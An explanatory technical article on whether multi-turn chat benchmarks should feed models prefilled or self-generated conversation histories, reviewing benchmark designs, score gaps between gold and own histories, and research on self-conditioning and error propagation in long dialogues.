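# Prefilled and Self-Generated Conversation Histories in Tests of Long Dialogue

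## Who writes the earlier turns in a test of long dialogue?

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages from a user. Most people ask it something, read the reply, and ask again. Researchers test chat models on long dialogues because some failures appear only late. A model may follow an instruction for three replies and then drop it, or contradict advice from earlier in the conversation.

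To grade a model's sixth reply, a tester needs five earlier exchanges, including the assistant's replies. The tester can supply a *prefilled history*, in which people or another model wrote those replies, or have the tested model write them turn by turn, which produces a *self-generated history*. With a prefilled history, the tester sends only one request, and every model gets the same earlier turns. A self-generated history is closer to ordinary use but differs for each model. Testers report the results of both methods as a measure of how well a model handles multi-turn dialogue.

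### The message list

The tester has this choice because a chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a widely used open-source library for running models, lists the common roles as "user", "assistant" (for messages from the model) and "system" (for directives on how the model should act, usually at the start). Software called a chat template turns the list into one long sequence, with special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. The model computes its next reply from that sequence. It has no separate memory of having written the assistant messages, and the format does not record who wrote them.

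Commercial services work the same way. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide for the Claude models, the service is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with every request, and earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". OpenAI also describes each request as independent and stateless. Its technical reference describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions", not as verified. OpenAI can also store a conversation on its servers, but the developer can still start it with ready-made messages, including assistant messages.

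Hidden reasoning is an exception. Many current models write out some reasoning before the visible reply. OpenAI returns this reasoning to the developer in encrypted form, to send back with the next request, and some models can then draw on their reasoning from all earlier turns. A reply typed by a tester has no such reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes stricter rules for recent Claude models. A block of reasoning works only if everything before it in the conversation is unchanged, and a model can read the blocks of only some other models. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, cannot read those of Claude Fable 5.1. For models that reuse their reasoning, a self-generated history can contain more than its visible words, so a tester who copies only the words gives the model a slightly different input.

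The word "prefill" also has a narrower meaning. Anthropic uses it for text in an assistant message at the very end of the message list, which the model then continues. Hugging Face gives the example of a developer who types the opening characters of a structured data record so that the model carries on in that format. This kind of prefill fixes the first words of the current reply, whereas a prefilled history fixes past replies and leaves the current one entirely to the model. Claude models later than the 4.5 generation return an error if given a prefill of this kind, but they still accept earlier assistant messages that the developer wrote.

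### Two independent choices

The tester chooses separately how to produce each side of the conversation. *Scripted user turns* are messages that the tester fixes before the test and that stay the same whatever the model replies. A *reactive user* is a person, or a model simulating one, whose next message depends on the last reply. The assistant's earlier replies are either prefilled or self-generated.

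In an invented conversation about a trip to Lisbon, the user asks at turn 1 for all prices in Canadian dollars. At turn 3 the user asks about museum tickets, and the reply mistakenly gives the prices in euros. At turn 6 the user asks what a day trip to Sintra would cost, and the tester checks whether the answer is in Canadian dollars.

With a prefilled history, the tested model receives six user messages and five finished replies at once, and writes only the reply at turn 6. Grading only this reply is called *final-turn scoring*. The content of the reply at turn 3 depends on where the history came from. In a *gold history*, whose replies someone has checked and takes to be correct, the museum prices are in dollars. If the replies came unchecked from another model, the *source model*, the prices may still be in euros. The tested model then receives a mistake, labeled as the assistant's, that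 it might never have made itself.

With scripted user turns and self-generated replies, the same test takes six requests. The model answers turn 1, the test software adds that answer and the user's second message to the list, and the process repeats. Euros appear at turn 3 only if the model being tested writes them. The software sends the user's fourth message, such as a question about restaurants, either way. If the scripted user turns come from a recorded conversation, the procedure is called a *replay*.

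A reactive user might object at turn 4 and ask for dollars again. The objection repeats the instruction much closer to turn 6, and only the model that made the mistake gets this reminder. That model and one that made no mistake then reach the Sintra question with different user messages in their histories, as well as different replies.

The remaining combination, a reactive user with prefilled replies, can occur only in a mixed test, where a prefilled opening leads into live turns. If every earlier reply is prefilled, the model has not yet written anything for the user to react to.

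### Where existing benchmarks fall

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) prefills the earlier replies and scores only the model's reply to the final user message. It has 273 conversations of at most ten turns. Some test whether a model still obeys an instruction from the first turn, such as a ban on films with UK age ratings of 15 or 18. Others test whether it remembers a detail that the last request needs but does not mention, whether it can go back to an earlier version of a document, or whether it stands by earlier replies when the user contradicts them.

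Language models drafted these conversations. A planner devised a strategy to make the assistant fail, a second agent wrote the user's messages, and a responder played the assistant. The software picked the responder at random from six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The planner revised its strategy during the conversation, and the software saved the conversation if the responder failed or discarded it if it reached the turn limit first. Human annotators then reviewed and edited the drafts, and accepted an example only if at least three of the six models failed on it. The best score among the same six models on the finished test was 41.4%, which partly reflects this selection rule.

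The simulated user in MultiChallenge reacted to the responder, but every line is fixed for a model that takes the test afterwards. This makes the category that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues call self-coherence odd, because the earlier replies with which the tested model must be consistent usually came from a different model. In one example, an earlier reply tells the user to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi, and the user later assumes that only choosing a book remains. The tested model should point out the missing step.

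*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a gold history, or "golden context". GPT-4 generated more than 1,000 samples for each of 13 tasks. Five annotators screened the samples and kept only those that all five judged to be of high quality, which left 1,388 dialogues with 4,208 turns. Unlike MultiChallenge, this benchmark grades every turn. GPT-4 scores the tested model's answer to turn 1 from 1 to 10, and for turn 2 the model sees the gold reply to turn 1 instead of its own answer. The dialogue's score is the lowest score of any turn.

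Bai and colleagues use gold replies in the history instead of the model's own for two reasons. Later user messages often presuppose a particular earlier reply, especially in tasks where the assistant has to ask for clarification, so gold replies keep the dialogue coherent. They also consider it fairer to compare models on the same history. They recognize that a model can pick up the pattern of good answers from the gold replies, and they take the lowest score partly to guard against this. In the self-correction task, however, the first gold reply is deliberately wrong or imprecise, because the model has to correct it after the user complains.

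In both MT-Bench and RMTBench, the user's turns are scripted and the model being tested writes its own replies. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 two-turn questions for MT-Bench. In one, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks for it to be rewritten with every sentence starting with the letter A. Every model gets the same second message but rewrites its own post.

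*RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from one self-generated reply per conversation to around twenty. It tests role-play with 80 characters and contains only user messages, more than 8,000, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and human inspectors checked. The tested model writes every reply. Xiang and colleagues chose this design because they consider preset histories a poor match for real conversations. They built each long dialogue by joining four shorter blocks for the same character, so the model's own earlier replies remain in the conversation across several changes of subject.

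*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the script with a simulated user that reacts to the tested model. After each reply, a language model records what the tested model did, such as asking a question or breaking a constraint. Fixed rules then determine the user's next move, such as correcting the model or supplying a missing fact, and a language model puts that move into words. Each of the 490 scenarios also fixes the final request and the order in which facts are revealed, so conversations can vary but still end on the same problem. Only the last reply is scored, although the tested model also writes the earlier ones.

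| | Earlier replies prefilled | Earlier replies self-generated |
|---|---|---|
| **User's messages fixed in advance** | MultiChallenge, MT-Bench-101 | MT-Bench, RMTBench |
| **User reacts to the tested model** | Only in mixed tests | TurnFlow |

In their comparison of benchmarks, Chen and colleagues classify MT-Bench, MT-Bench-101 and MultiChallenge as not reactive. This label is accurate for the user's messages, but it hides the difference between the two cells in the top row.

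Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) group the tests differently in *One Battle After Another*, but their three groups match the three filled cells fairly well. The first group contains static conversation logs, such as MultiChallenge, in which the model answers only the final message. Jia and colleagues accept that these logs allow a controlled comparison, but object that they miss how a model's earlier replies shape the conversation. The second group, which includes MT-Bench, uses fixed sequences of user messages. They object that people have to write these sequences, which keeps them short, and that the sequences become outdated as developers optimise their models for them. In the third group, language models simulate the user, and the conversations can drift out of control or carry the simulator's biases.

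Their own benchmark, EvolIF, fits partly in more than one row of the table. A random process decides which topics and constraints the user will raise, regardless of what the tested model has said. But the length of the conversation depends on the model, because the simulated user ends the conversation after the model fails three times in a row.

### Two quantities

The two methods estimate different things, and a little notation makes the difference exact. Let *h* be a history that ends on a user message, *y* the model's next reply, and *s*(*h*, *y*) the score of that reply. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so write *M*(· | *h*) for the probabilities that it gives to the possible replies. The expected score after one fixed history is

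V(h) = E[ s(h, y) ], with y drawn from M(· | h).

Final-turn scoring estimates V(*h*), usually as an average over the histories in a benchmark.

In the other method the history is itself random. Let *U* stand for the user, scripted or reactive, with messages u₁, u₂ and so on, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the model's replies. The probability that the Lisbon conversation arrives at turn 6 with history *h* is

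P(h) = U(u₁) · M(a₁ | u₁) · U(u₂ | u₁, a₁) · … · M(a₅ | u₁, a₁, …, u₅) · U(u₆ | u₁, a₁, …, a₅).

The expected score over the histories that the model itself would produce is then

J = E[ V(h) ], with h drawn from P.

J depends on *M* through both the graded reply and the history before it, while V(*h*) depends on *M* only through the graded reply. J also depends on *U*, so the same model can have different values of J with a scripted user and a reactive one.

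Who writes the earlier turns can change which model scores higher. In an invented example with a scripted user, one model slips into euros at turn 3 in 30% of its conversations. It passes the test at turn 6 in 90% of cases after a clean history and 50% after a slip. It therefore scores 90% on a gold history, 50% on a prefilled history that contains the slip, and 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78% on its own histories. A second model passes in 85% of cases after a clean history and 50% after a slip, but slips in only 5% of its conversations, so it scores about 83% on its own histories. The second model scores higher than the first only when each model writes its own history.

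The two quantities are equal if the supplied histories are a fair sample of what the tested model would have written with the same user. They are also equal if the earlier replies don't affect the graded one, so that V(*h*) is the same for every possible history. A question at turn 6 that is unrelated to the rest of the conversation may come close to meeting this second condition. Otherwise, the two quantities are equal only if the gains and losses from different histories happen to cancel.

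Researchers often describe the contrast in terms from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. *On-policy* context is text that the tested model produced itself, and *off-policy* context is text from any other source. Prefilled histories are usually off-policy, but a tester can also record a model's conversations and later feed them back to the same model. One such transcript gives V(*h*) for a single history. The average over many of them estimates J, provided the user behaved the same way in the recordings and the tester also sends back any hidden reasoning the model would have had.

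## How much do scores change when a model reads correct replies instead of its own?

The most direct way to measure the difference between V(*h*) and J is to run one model twice on the same questions, once after a gold history and once after its own replies. *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) did this with five models from 2023. The benchmark has 168 dialogues with 1,170 turns, and the gold replies are GPT-4 outputs that people checked.

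The comparison covers three kinds of dialogue. In *recollection*, the user sets a rule in the first message, such as using no commas or starting every reply with the letter O, and then asks unrelated questions. A program counts the replies that obey the rule. In *expansion*, the user provides a document and asks for seven separate tasks, such as translating a paragraph or listing the people in the text. In *refinement*, the user asks for one piece of work, such as a summary, and adds a requirement at each turn. GPT-4 grades the expansion and refinement replies. Scores are out of 10. Each cell below gives the score after the model's own replies, then the score after gold replies.

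| Dialogue type | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B | Qwen-chat-14B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection | 9.71 → 9.89 | 4.64 → 7.32 | 4.43 → 7.00 | 5.25 → 7.29 | 3.21 → 7.11 |
| Expansion | 9.07 → 9.20 | 6.70 → 6.87 | 7.58 → 7.63 | 6.98 → 7.02 | 7.42 → 7.47 |
| Refinement | 7.85 → 7.86 | 6.37 → 7.15 | 6.11 → 6.95 | 6.58 → 7.38 | 6.77 → 7.17 |

Mixtral followed the opening rule in about a third of its replies when it read its own earlier replies, and in 71% when it read gold replies. The gold history also removed most of the differences between the four weaker models' recollection scores, which ranged from 3.21 to 5.25 with their own histories and from 7.00 to 7.32 with the gold one.

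GPT-4 gained almost nothing from the gold replies, which Kwan and colleagues attribute to how few errors it makes. But GPT-4 also wrote those replies, so its two histories probably differed little. On the expansion tasks, no model gained more than 0.17. Each of these tasks depends on the document rather than the previous answer, so a poor translation at turn 2 doesn't affect a list of names at turn 3.

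### Blocked errors and worked examples

One of the two causes Kwan and colleagues give for the gains is that gold replies stop *error propagation*, in which an early mistake spoils later answers. In refinement dialogues, models often picked the wrong paragraph of the document at the first turn and then applied every later requirement to it. The team also examined 200 replies that scored far below the same model's answer to a single-message version of the request. They traced 48% of these failures to earlier errors and 49.5% to instructions the model ignored.

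The other cause is that gold replies serve as worked examples. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their input without further training, an ability called in-context learning. If the first message bans commas, several earlier replies without commas demonstrate the rule as clearly as that message states it.

The single-message scores in MT-Eval offer a rough check. When no long conversation separated the rule from the question, the four weaker models scored between 6.46 and 7.54 on recollection, about the same as after a gold history. The gold replies therefore mostly restored what these models lose over a conversation. They could have done so by keeping the models' earlier errors out of the history, or by providing examples that made up for the growing distance from the rule.

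Kwan and colleagues then tested the example effect on its own. The model had to sort a document into one of 13 categories after four or nine earlier turns in which the assistant had labeled other documents. They changed only those earlier turns. The table gives the percentage of documents each model classified correctly.

| Model | No history | Correct labels | Correct labels, all one category | Random labels, turn 5 | Random labels, turn 10 |
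|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 75 | 81 | 70 | 62 | 28 |
| Qwen-chat-14B | 94 | 94 | 86 | 68 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B | 94 | 96 | 95 | 80 | 70 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 88 | 95 | 94 | 60 | 54 |

Correct labels in the history raised scores by 0 to 7 points compared with no history. The benefit was about as large when none of the earlier documents belonged to the current document's category, so the models weren't just copying a matching label. Random labels had a much larger effect, lowering GPT-4's score by 11 points and Vicuna's by 47 at turn 10.

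In this task, examples matter mainly because bad ones do harm. The two causes therefore overlap, since a wrong label can mislead a model because the model treats it as an example. The experiment exaggerates the harm because a random label is wrong about twelve times in thirteen, whereas the same five models classified 79% to 95% of documents correctly when they wrote their own labels. The experiment also does not establish the strength of *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors once its context shows errors of its own.

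Correct replies can also lower a model's score. When every earlier label was correct but named the same category, Vicuna scored 5 points lower than with no history, and Qwen scored 8 points lower.

### Earlier answers that supply facts

A gold reply can also contain part of the answer. Kwan and colleagues took dialogues in which each question builds on the previous reply and rewrote the questions to make sense on their own. All eleven models in the full benchmark scored higher when given the conversation than when given only the rewritten question, by 0.02 to 0.79 points. They attribute this to in-context examples. But in their illustration, a puzzle about how many brothers a man has, the earlier replies had worked out most of the solution.

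Whether a model reads correct replies or its own matters for *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues' (2025) test of factual answers. It has 801 final questions on finance, law and medicine, each preceded by one to four scripted questions. Normally the tested model answers all of them, and the software scores only the last answer. The main score, factual F1, combines the share of reference facts that the answer covers with the share of the answer's statements that the reference supports. A separate score measures how far the answer contradicts the reference.

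For 100 of the finance questions, annotators used search engines and other tools to write well-sourced answers to the lead-up questions. These answers replaced the replies by Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. With this gold history, the model gave more accurate final answers, with fewer contradictions, than it did after its own replies. It also did better with the gold history than with no history.

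Here, gold replies led to higher scores than an empty history, so they did more than prevent errors. They probably helped in part by telling a small model things it didn't know. Another experiment with the same model makes this more plausible. On the full benchmark, its factual F1 was 17.7% after its own replies and 41.0% when it could also consult retrieved reference documents at each turn. A gold history of researched answers therefore partly tests how well a model reads, and a model that already knows the facts has less to gain from it.

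Chen, Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment that added faults to the history instead of removing them. They took 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well when asked in isolation and changed only the content of the turn before the final question. That turn contained correct but unrelated material, an error on an unrelated subject, or an error on the subject of the question. Factual scores fell in that order and contradictions rose, with the related error having by far the largest effect. Some drop was likely under any change of context because the team had picked questions on which GPT-4o scored especially well, but that selection can't explain the order of the three results.

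The relationship is weaker when models write their own histories. The quality of the intermediate replies correlated with the factual score of the final answer at *r* = 0.36, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation in final scores. This probably overstates the effect of the history, because a model that knows little about bond markets will answer both the lead-up questions and the final question badly, whether or not one answer influences the other.

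Exchanging histories between models avoids that problem, but the results were more mixed. Weaker models became more accurate and contradicted the reference less when they read GPT-4o's replies. When GPT-4o read Qwen-2.5-7B's replies, it wrote longer answers that covered the facts better but contradicted the reference much more. A tester who looked only at the factual score would conclude that the weaker model's replies had helped GPT-4o.

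### What determines the size of the gap

A small extension of the Lisbon example puts these effects together. Suppose a model's own history contains a relevant mistake with probability *p*, and that such a mistake lowers the expected score of the graded reply by *d* points. Suppose also that gold replies raise the score by *b* points compared with error-free replies by the model itself, because they provide examples or facts. Then

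V(gold) − J = p · d + b.

In the Lisbon example, *p* is 0.3, *d* is 40 points and *b* is zero, which gives 12 points, the difference between 90% and 78%. Strong models should have a small *p*, and *d* should be small if the turns are independent. The value of *b* should be largest where every turn repeats the same format, and it is negative if the gold replies set an unhelpful example.

The best evidence on *d* comes from *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models obey the system message at the start of a conversation. The benchmark has 500 conversations, each with a system message and five user turns. Later turns depend on earlier ones in 356 conversations, and each turn stands alone in the other 144. The researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with correct ones and compared the results turn by turn. No reply precedes the first turn, so any difference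 there is random variation, and they used it to judge the differences on later turns.

Correct replies raised scores overall, and more clearly in the dependent conversations. In the independent ones, the changes were about as large as the random variation at turn 1. Among the models compared, ERNIE-4 had the largest drop in score over the five turns and also gained the most from correct replies.

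A model's strength predicts the size of the change less reliably than how much the turns depend on each other. KnowMT-Bench scores models on a single question and on a conversation containing their own replies, and the drop between the two roughly indicates how much a model's own history lowers its score. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 24.3% to 19.5%. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same in both settings (18.4% and 18.7%), as did Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the comparison (28.2% and 27.9%).

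### Does the gap persist in models from 2026?

The choice of history still affects scores, but the effect now varies more by task. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared each model's scores on *Hy-MultiTurn*, a Chinese-language benchmark, when it read its own history and when it read one written by GPT-5.5. Nobody certified every GPT-5.5 reply as correct, so this prefilled history comes from a strong model but isn't a gold history. The experiment covered 17 configurations, with some models tested both with and without extended reasoning.

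One set of tasks tests whether the model accounts for a fact the user mentioned in passing, such as owning a cat, when it recommends flowers dozens of turns later. Another tests whether it uses the latest figures after the user has revised prices or dates many times. A third tests whether it refuses to draw up an action plan, such as a quarantine list, before the formal conditions for acting are met. Each score is the weighted percentage of requirements met, first with the model's own history and then with GPT-5.5's.

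| Model | Early fact | Revised figures | Withheld action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 | 44.3 → 53.4 | 61.3 → 75.4 | 56.5 → 55.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.2 → 71.9 | 85.5 → 85.7 | 62.3 → 62.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 → 61.8 | 87.8 → 88.0 | 67.4 → 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.5 → 53.8 | 76.8 → 87.2 | 70.0 → 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 → 66.3 | 50.1 → 65.0 | 56.7 → 63.2 |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 46.4 → 51.5 | 43.0 → 73.0 | 63.2 → 50.3 |

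The task with revised figures has the largest and most consistent gap, and all 17 configurations scored higher on it when they read correct replies. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored above 84% on their own histories, gained less than half a point. The other 14 gained between 7 and 30 points. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to summaries in the models' own replies, which repeat outdated values that then compete with the user's latest figures. In the formula, both *p* and *d* are high for most models on this task.

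The early-fact task has a different explanation. GPT-5.5 tended to turn a casual remark about a cat into an explicit condition, such as choosing only plants that are safe for pets, so a model reading that reply had the condition already stated for it. This is the kind of benefit *b* describes. On the withheld-action task, the user usually states the conditions openly and the dialogues are only 12 to 15 turns long, so earlier replies can do less to hurt or help later ones.

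The apparent losses are uncertain because this experiment used a single run with 34 or 35 tasks of each kind. With its own history, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.6% on early facts in this experiment but 68.0% in the main benchmark, which averages three runs and three judges. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 70.0% on withheld action in this experiment and 62.5% in the main benchmark. Most of the two models' losses may therefore come from own-history scores that were high by chance. The large gains on revised figures remain when compared with the main benchmark's scores.

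*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction following in 14 recent models and scored their final replies. In conversations of four to ten turns, the models followed format rules from the first message as often as rules from the last. In MT-Eval's recollection task, by contrast, weaker models quickly stopped following the opening rule. But in *ComplexIF*, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies for every model, including small ones such as Qwen3.5 4B. The stable scores could mean that newer models retain instructions better, or that a strong model's earlier replies helped them follow the rules.

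*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares both kinds of history in a setting where every turn has the same format. Nine models played a controller and read either their own earlier transmissions or the real controller's. Averaged over all prompts, reading the real transmissions did not significantly improve ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, although all nine models chose individual words closer to the controller's. A score for avoiding invented facts fell from 2.9 to 2.4 with the real transmissions. Real controllers volunteer wind readings and altimeter settings, and the models copied this habit but made up the numbers.

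The difference also depended heavily on the prompt. With light instructions, the two kinds of history gave indistinguishable results. With one overloaded prompt, similarity scores dropped within the first ten turns and never recovered when the models read their own replies, but stayed level for all 36 turns when they read the real controller's transmissions.

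## Do a model's own errors breed more errors?

The formula in the previous section covers the effect of one mistake on one graded reply. In a long conversation, a mistake might also make further mistakes more likely, so that a model's error rate climbs as it reads more of its own errors. A gold history would hide this effect because it contains no mistakes to trigger it.

### The theory from imitation learning

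The problem is older than chat models. A language model first learns by predicting the next word of text that others wrote, but when it generates text, it continues its own words, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ranzato and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2015 using reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on its own outputs and receives a reward for good ones.

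The same mismatch occurs in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert's actions, such as those of a human driver. If the learner errs in a situation that the expert also gets into, it can end up in one that no demonstration covered. According to *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), the learner may then make larger errors, which lead to still less familiar situations.

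In the worst case the learner never gets back on track and loses every step from its first error onward. An error at step 1 of a task with T steps then costs T steps, an error at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected loss is

εT + ε(1 − ε)(T − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1),

which is of order εT² when ε is small. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that, for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the loss can't grow faster than this. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their bound as the smaller of T and εT², up to a constant factor. If each error cost only its own step, the loss would be εT.

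When ε is 1%, a learner that recovers immediately loses 0.2 of 20 steps on average, and one that never recovers loses 2.0. Over 40 steps the losses are 0.4 and 7.2, so doubling the length doubles the loss for the learner that recovers and almost quadruples it for the one that doesn't.

A gold history keeps a chat model in situations the expert would reach, so a test with gold histories estimates something like ε. How much worse the model does on its own histories depends on how well it recovers from mistakes. The theory gives only an upper limit on that loss, and the actual loss may be far smaller because a chat model can correct a mistake on its own or after a user points it out.

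In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that chat models build on their mistakes. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions, such as whether a number is prime. Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before explaining. GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then supported this by claiming that 9677 equals 13 × 745. When asked about such claims in a new session, for instance whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 recognized 87% of its false claims as false and ChatGPT 67%. The models had apparently made these claims to stay consistent with their opening answer.

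The models made these errors themselves, but each chain of errors stayed within one reply. Asking the models to think step by step before answering also removed most of the wrong answers. Testing whether an error in one reply causes new errors in later replies required a different experiment.

### A running total over 100 turns

Sinha and colleagues used a task so simple that small models can do a single step of it almost perfectly. The first message contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each later message names one word, and the model has to add that word's number to a running total and reply with the result.

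The scoring separates new errors from inherited ones. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after both words should be 57. Suppose the model replies 67, and the next word, "doubt", is worth −64. A reply of 3 then counts as correct, because 67 − 64 = 3. An old mistake can therefore lower *turn accuracy* (the share of correct updates) only by making the model worse at the next update.

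Sinha and colleagues ran the task on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to reply with only the number. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect at the first step. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to reach that point. The models' accuracy per turn also declined as the conversations went on.

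The decline could come from the growing length of the input or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history has no errors, any drop in accuracy since turn 1 must come from length. Histories with errors are just as long, so any further drop must come from the errors. Both causes mattered, and accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of errors rose.

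Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling errors in those histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but also became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, and a history of wrong totals is such a pattern. The drop that random labels caused in MT-Eval fits this explanation.

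Extended reasoning removed the effect. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong totals as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each turn afresh.

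The models didn't refer to their earlier totals in their reasoning. They could ignore those totals in this task because the user's messages contain every word that belongs in the sum, so a model can add them up again from the beginning. A model that has to revise its own draft cannot ignore the draft in the same way.

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which models without this special training can do when prompted, did not protect the Gemma3 models. This was harder to test with a prefilled history, because the models stopped reasoning if the earlier replies contained no reasoning, and changing only the final number made it contradict the reasoning above it. The researchers therefore had a program write complete but faulty reasoning for the earlier turns, and accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

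Although the effect is called self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues inserted the errors themselves. Their experiment measures how sensitive a model is to errors in the assistant's turns. It never tests a model on its own errors, so it can't show whether it matters who made them. Models' own errors may also follow patterns that artificial ones lack.

They do report two weaker pieces of evidence about errors that models really made. When Gemma3-12B was given only its most recent turns, it kept an accurate total for longer, although a shorter input could help for other reasons. They also searched records of failed attempts by AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, for cases where an agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48%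 on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. These estimates are rough because judging whether a single step is correct is partly subjective in such tasks, and the records contain only failures.

### An illustrative example of two models that tie

Two invented models show why this matters for choosing a history. Suppose the probability of an error in the next reply is

e = a + b · s,

where *s* is the share of earlier replies that contain an error. Here *a* is the error rate after a clean history, and *b* is the strength of self-conditioning (not the benefit of gold replies, as in the previous section). With a clean prefilled history, *s* is zero, so the test measures *a* alone.

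When the model writes its own history, *s* gradually approaches the model's own error rate. In a very long conversation the two are equal, so e = a + b · e, and therefore

e = a / (1 − b).

Both models below have an *a* of 5%. The table gives their error rates.

| | Model with b = 0.5 | Model with b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prefilled history | 5% | 5% |
| Prefilled history with errors in half the replies | 30% | 45% |
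| Own history, turn 10 | 9% | 14% |
| Own history, turn 100 | 10% | 18% |
| Own history, in the long run | 10% | 25% |

The two models make the same number of errors on the clean history, but when each works from its own history, one eventually makes two and a half times as many errors as the other. The difference takes time to appear, especially when *b* is large. A ten-turn test would show a gap of 5 points, compared with 15 in the long run.

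A tester could estimate *b* from prefilled histories alone, using figures like those in the second row. For the first model, the error rate rises by 25 percentage points when the share of past errors rises from 0 to 0.5, which gives a *b* of 0.5. The tester could then predict the error rate on self-generated histories, but the prediction is sound only if the relationship is close to a straight line and inserted errors have the same effect as the model's own.

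This kind of self-conditioning is also much milder than the worst case in imitation learning. Total errors eventually grow in proportion to the length of the conversation. They would grow with the square of the length only if a single mistake spoiled every later turn.

### Reasoning models that still follow wrong drafts

The thinking models in the running-total task could ignore earlier answers. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on a task that did not allow this. The models solved problems either from scratch or after reading a wrong solution to the same problem. The prompt included instructions to check that solution step by step, state whether it was correct, and then write their own.

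For each task, the drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on it, so a model sometimes read its own draft and sometimes another model's. The draft was always part of the user's message. Cheng and colleagues used only problems that these three models sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems (60 problems in all). The last column covers only the attempts in which the model declared the draft wrong.

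| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Draft that the model declared wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93 | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 | not reported |
| Nemotron-32B | 76 | 62 | 81 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 47 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 36 | 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 | 31 |

Even after correctly rejecting a draft, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 20 points lower than it did with no draft. Nemotron-32B, though, did better after rejecting a draft than with no draft. The last column probably overstates the models' performance, because it leaves out the attempts in which they missed the error.

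Rejected drafts also influenced the form of the models' solutions. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, so a program can measure how closely two solutions resemble each other. After reading a wrong draft, the models generally wrote solutions that resembled it more than the ones they wrote without it, even when they had declared the draft wrong.

A warning in the prompt did not reliably help either. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-120B scored 66% without a draft, 44% with a wrong draft, and 25% with a wrong draft and a warning that it was wrong.

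Both studies tested Qwen3 models, and their differing results limit what we can conclude from the running-total test. A hundred turns of wrong totals did not affect Qwen3 models with thinking on. But Qwen3-32B, also with thinking on, lost 16 points on the mathematics problems after one wrong draft, and 35 points on the Game of 24. Reasoning probably protects a model when it doesn't need the earlier text, but much less when the task requires it to read that text closely.

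The large proprietary models lost only 2 or 3 points on average, and nothing on some problem sets. But the two Gemini models had near-perfect scores, and Cheng and colleagues did not test the proprietary models on the other tasks because of the cost. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered questions about geometric shapes using up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 38% when the history contained two copies of the same wrong assistant answer.

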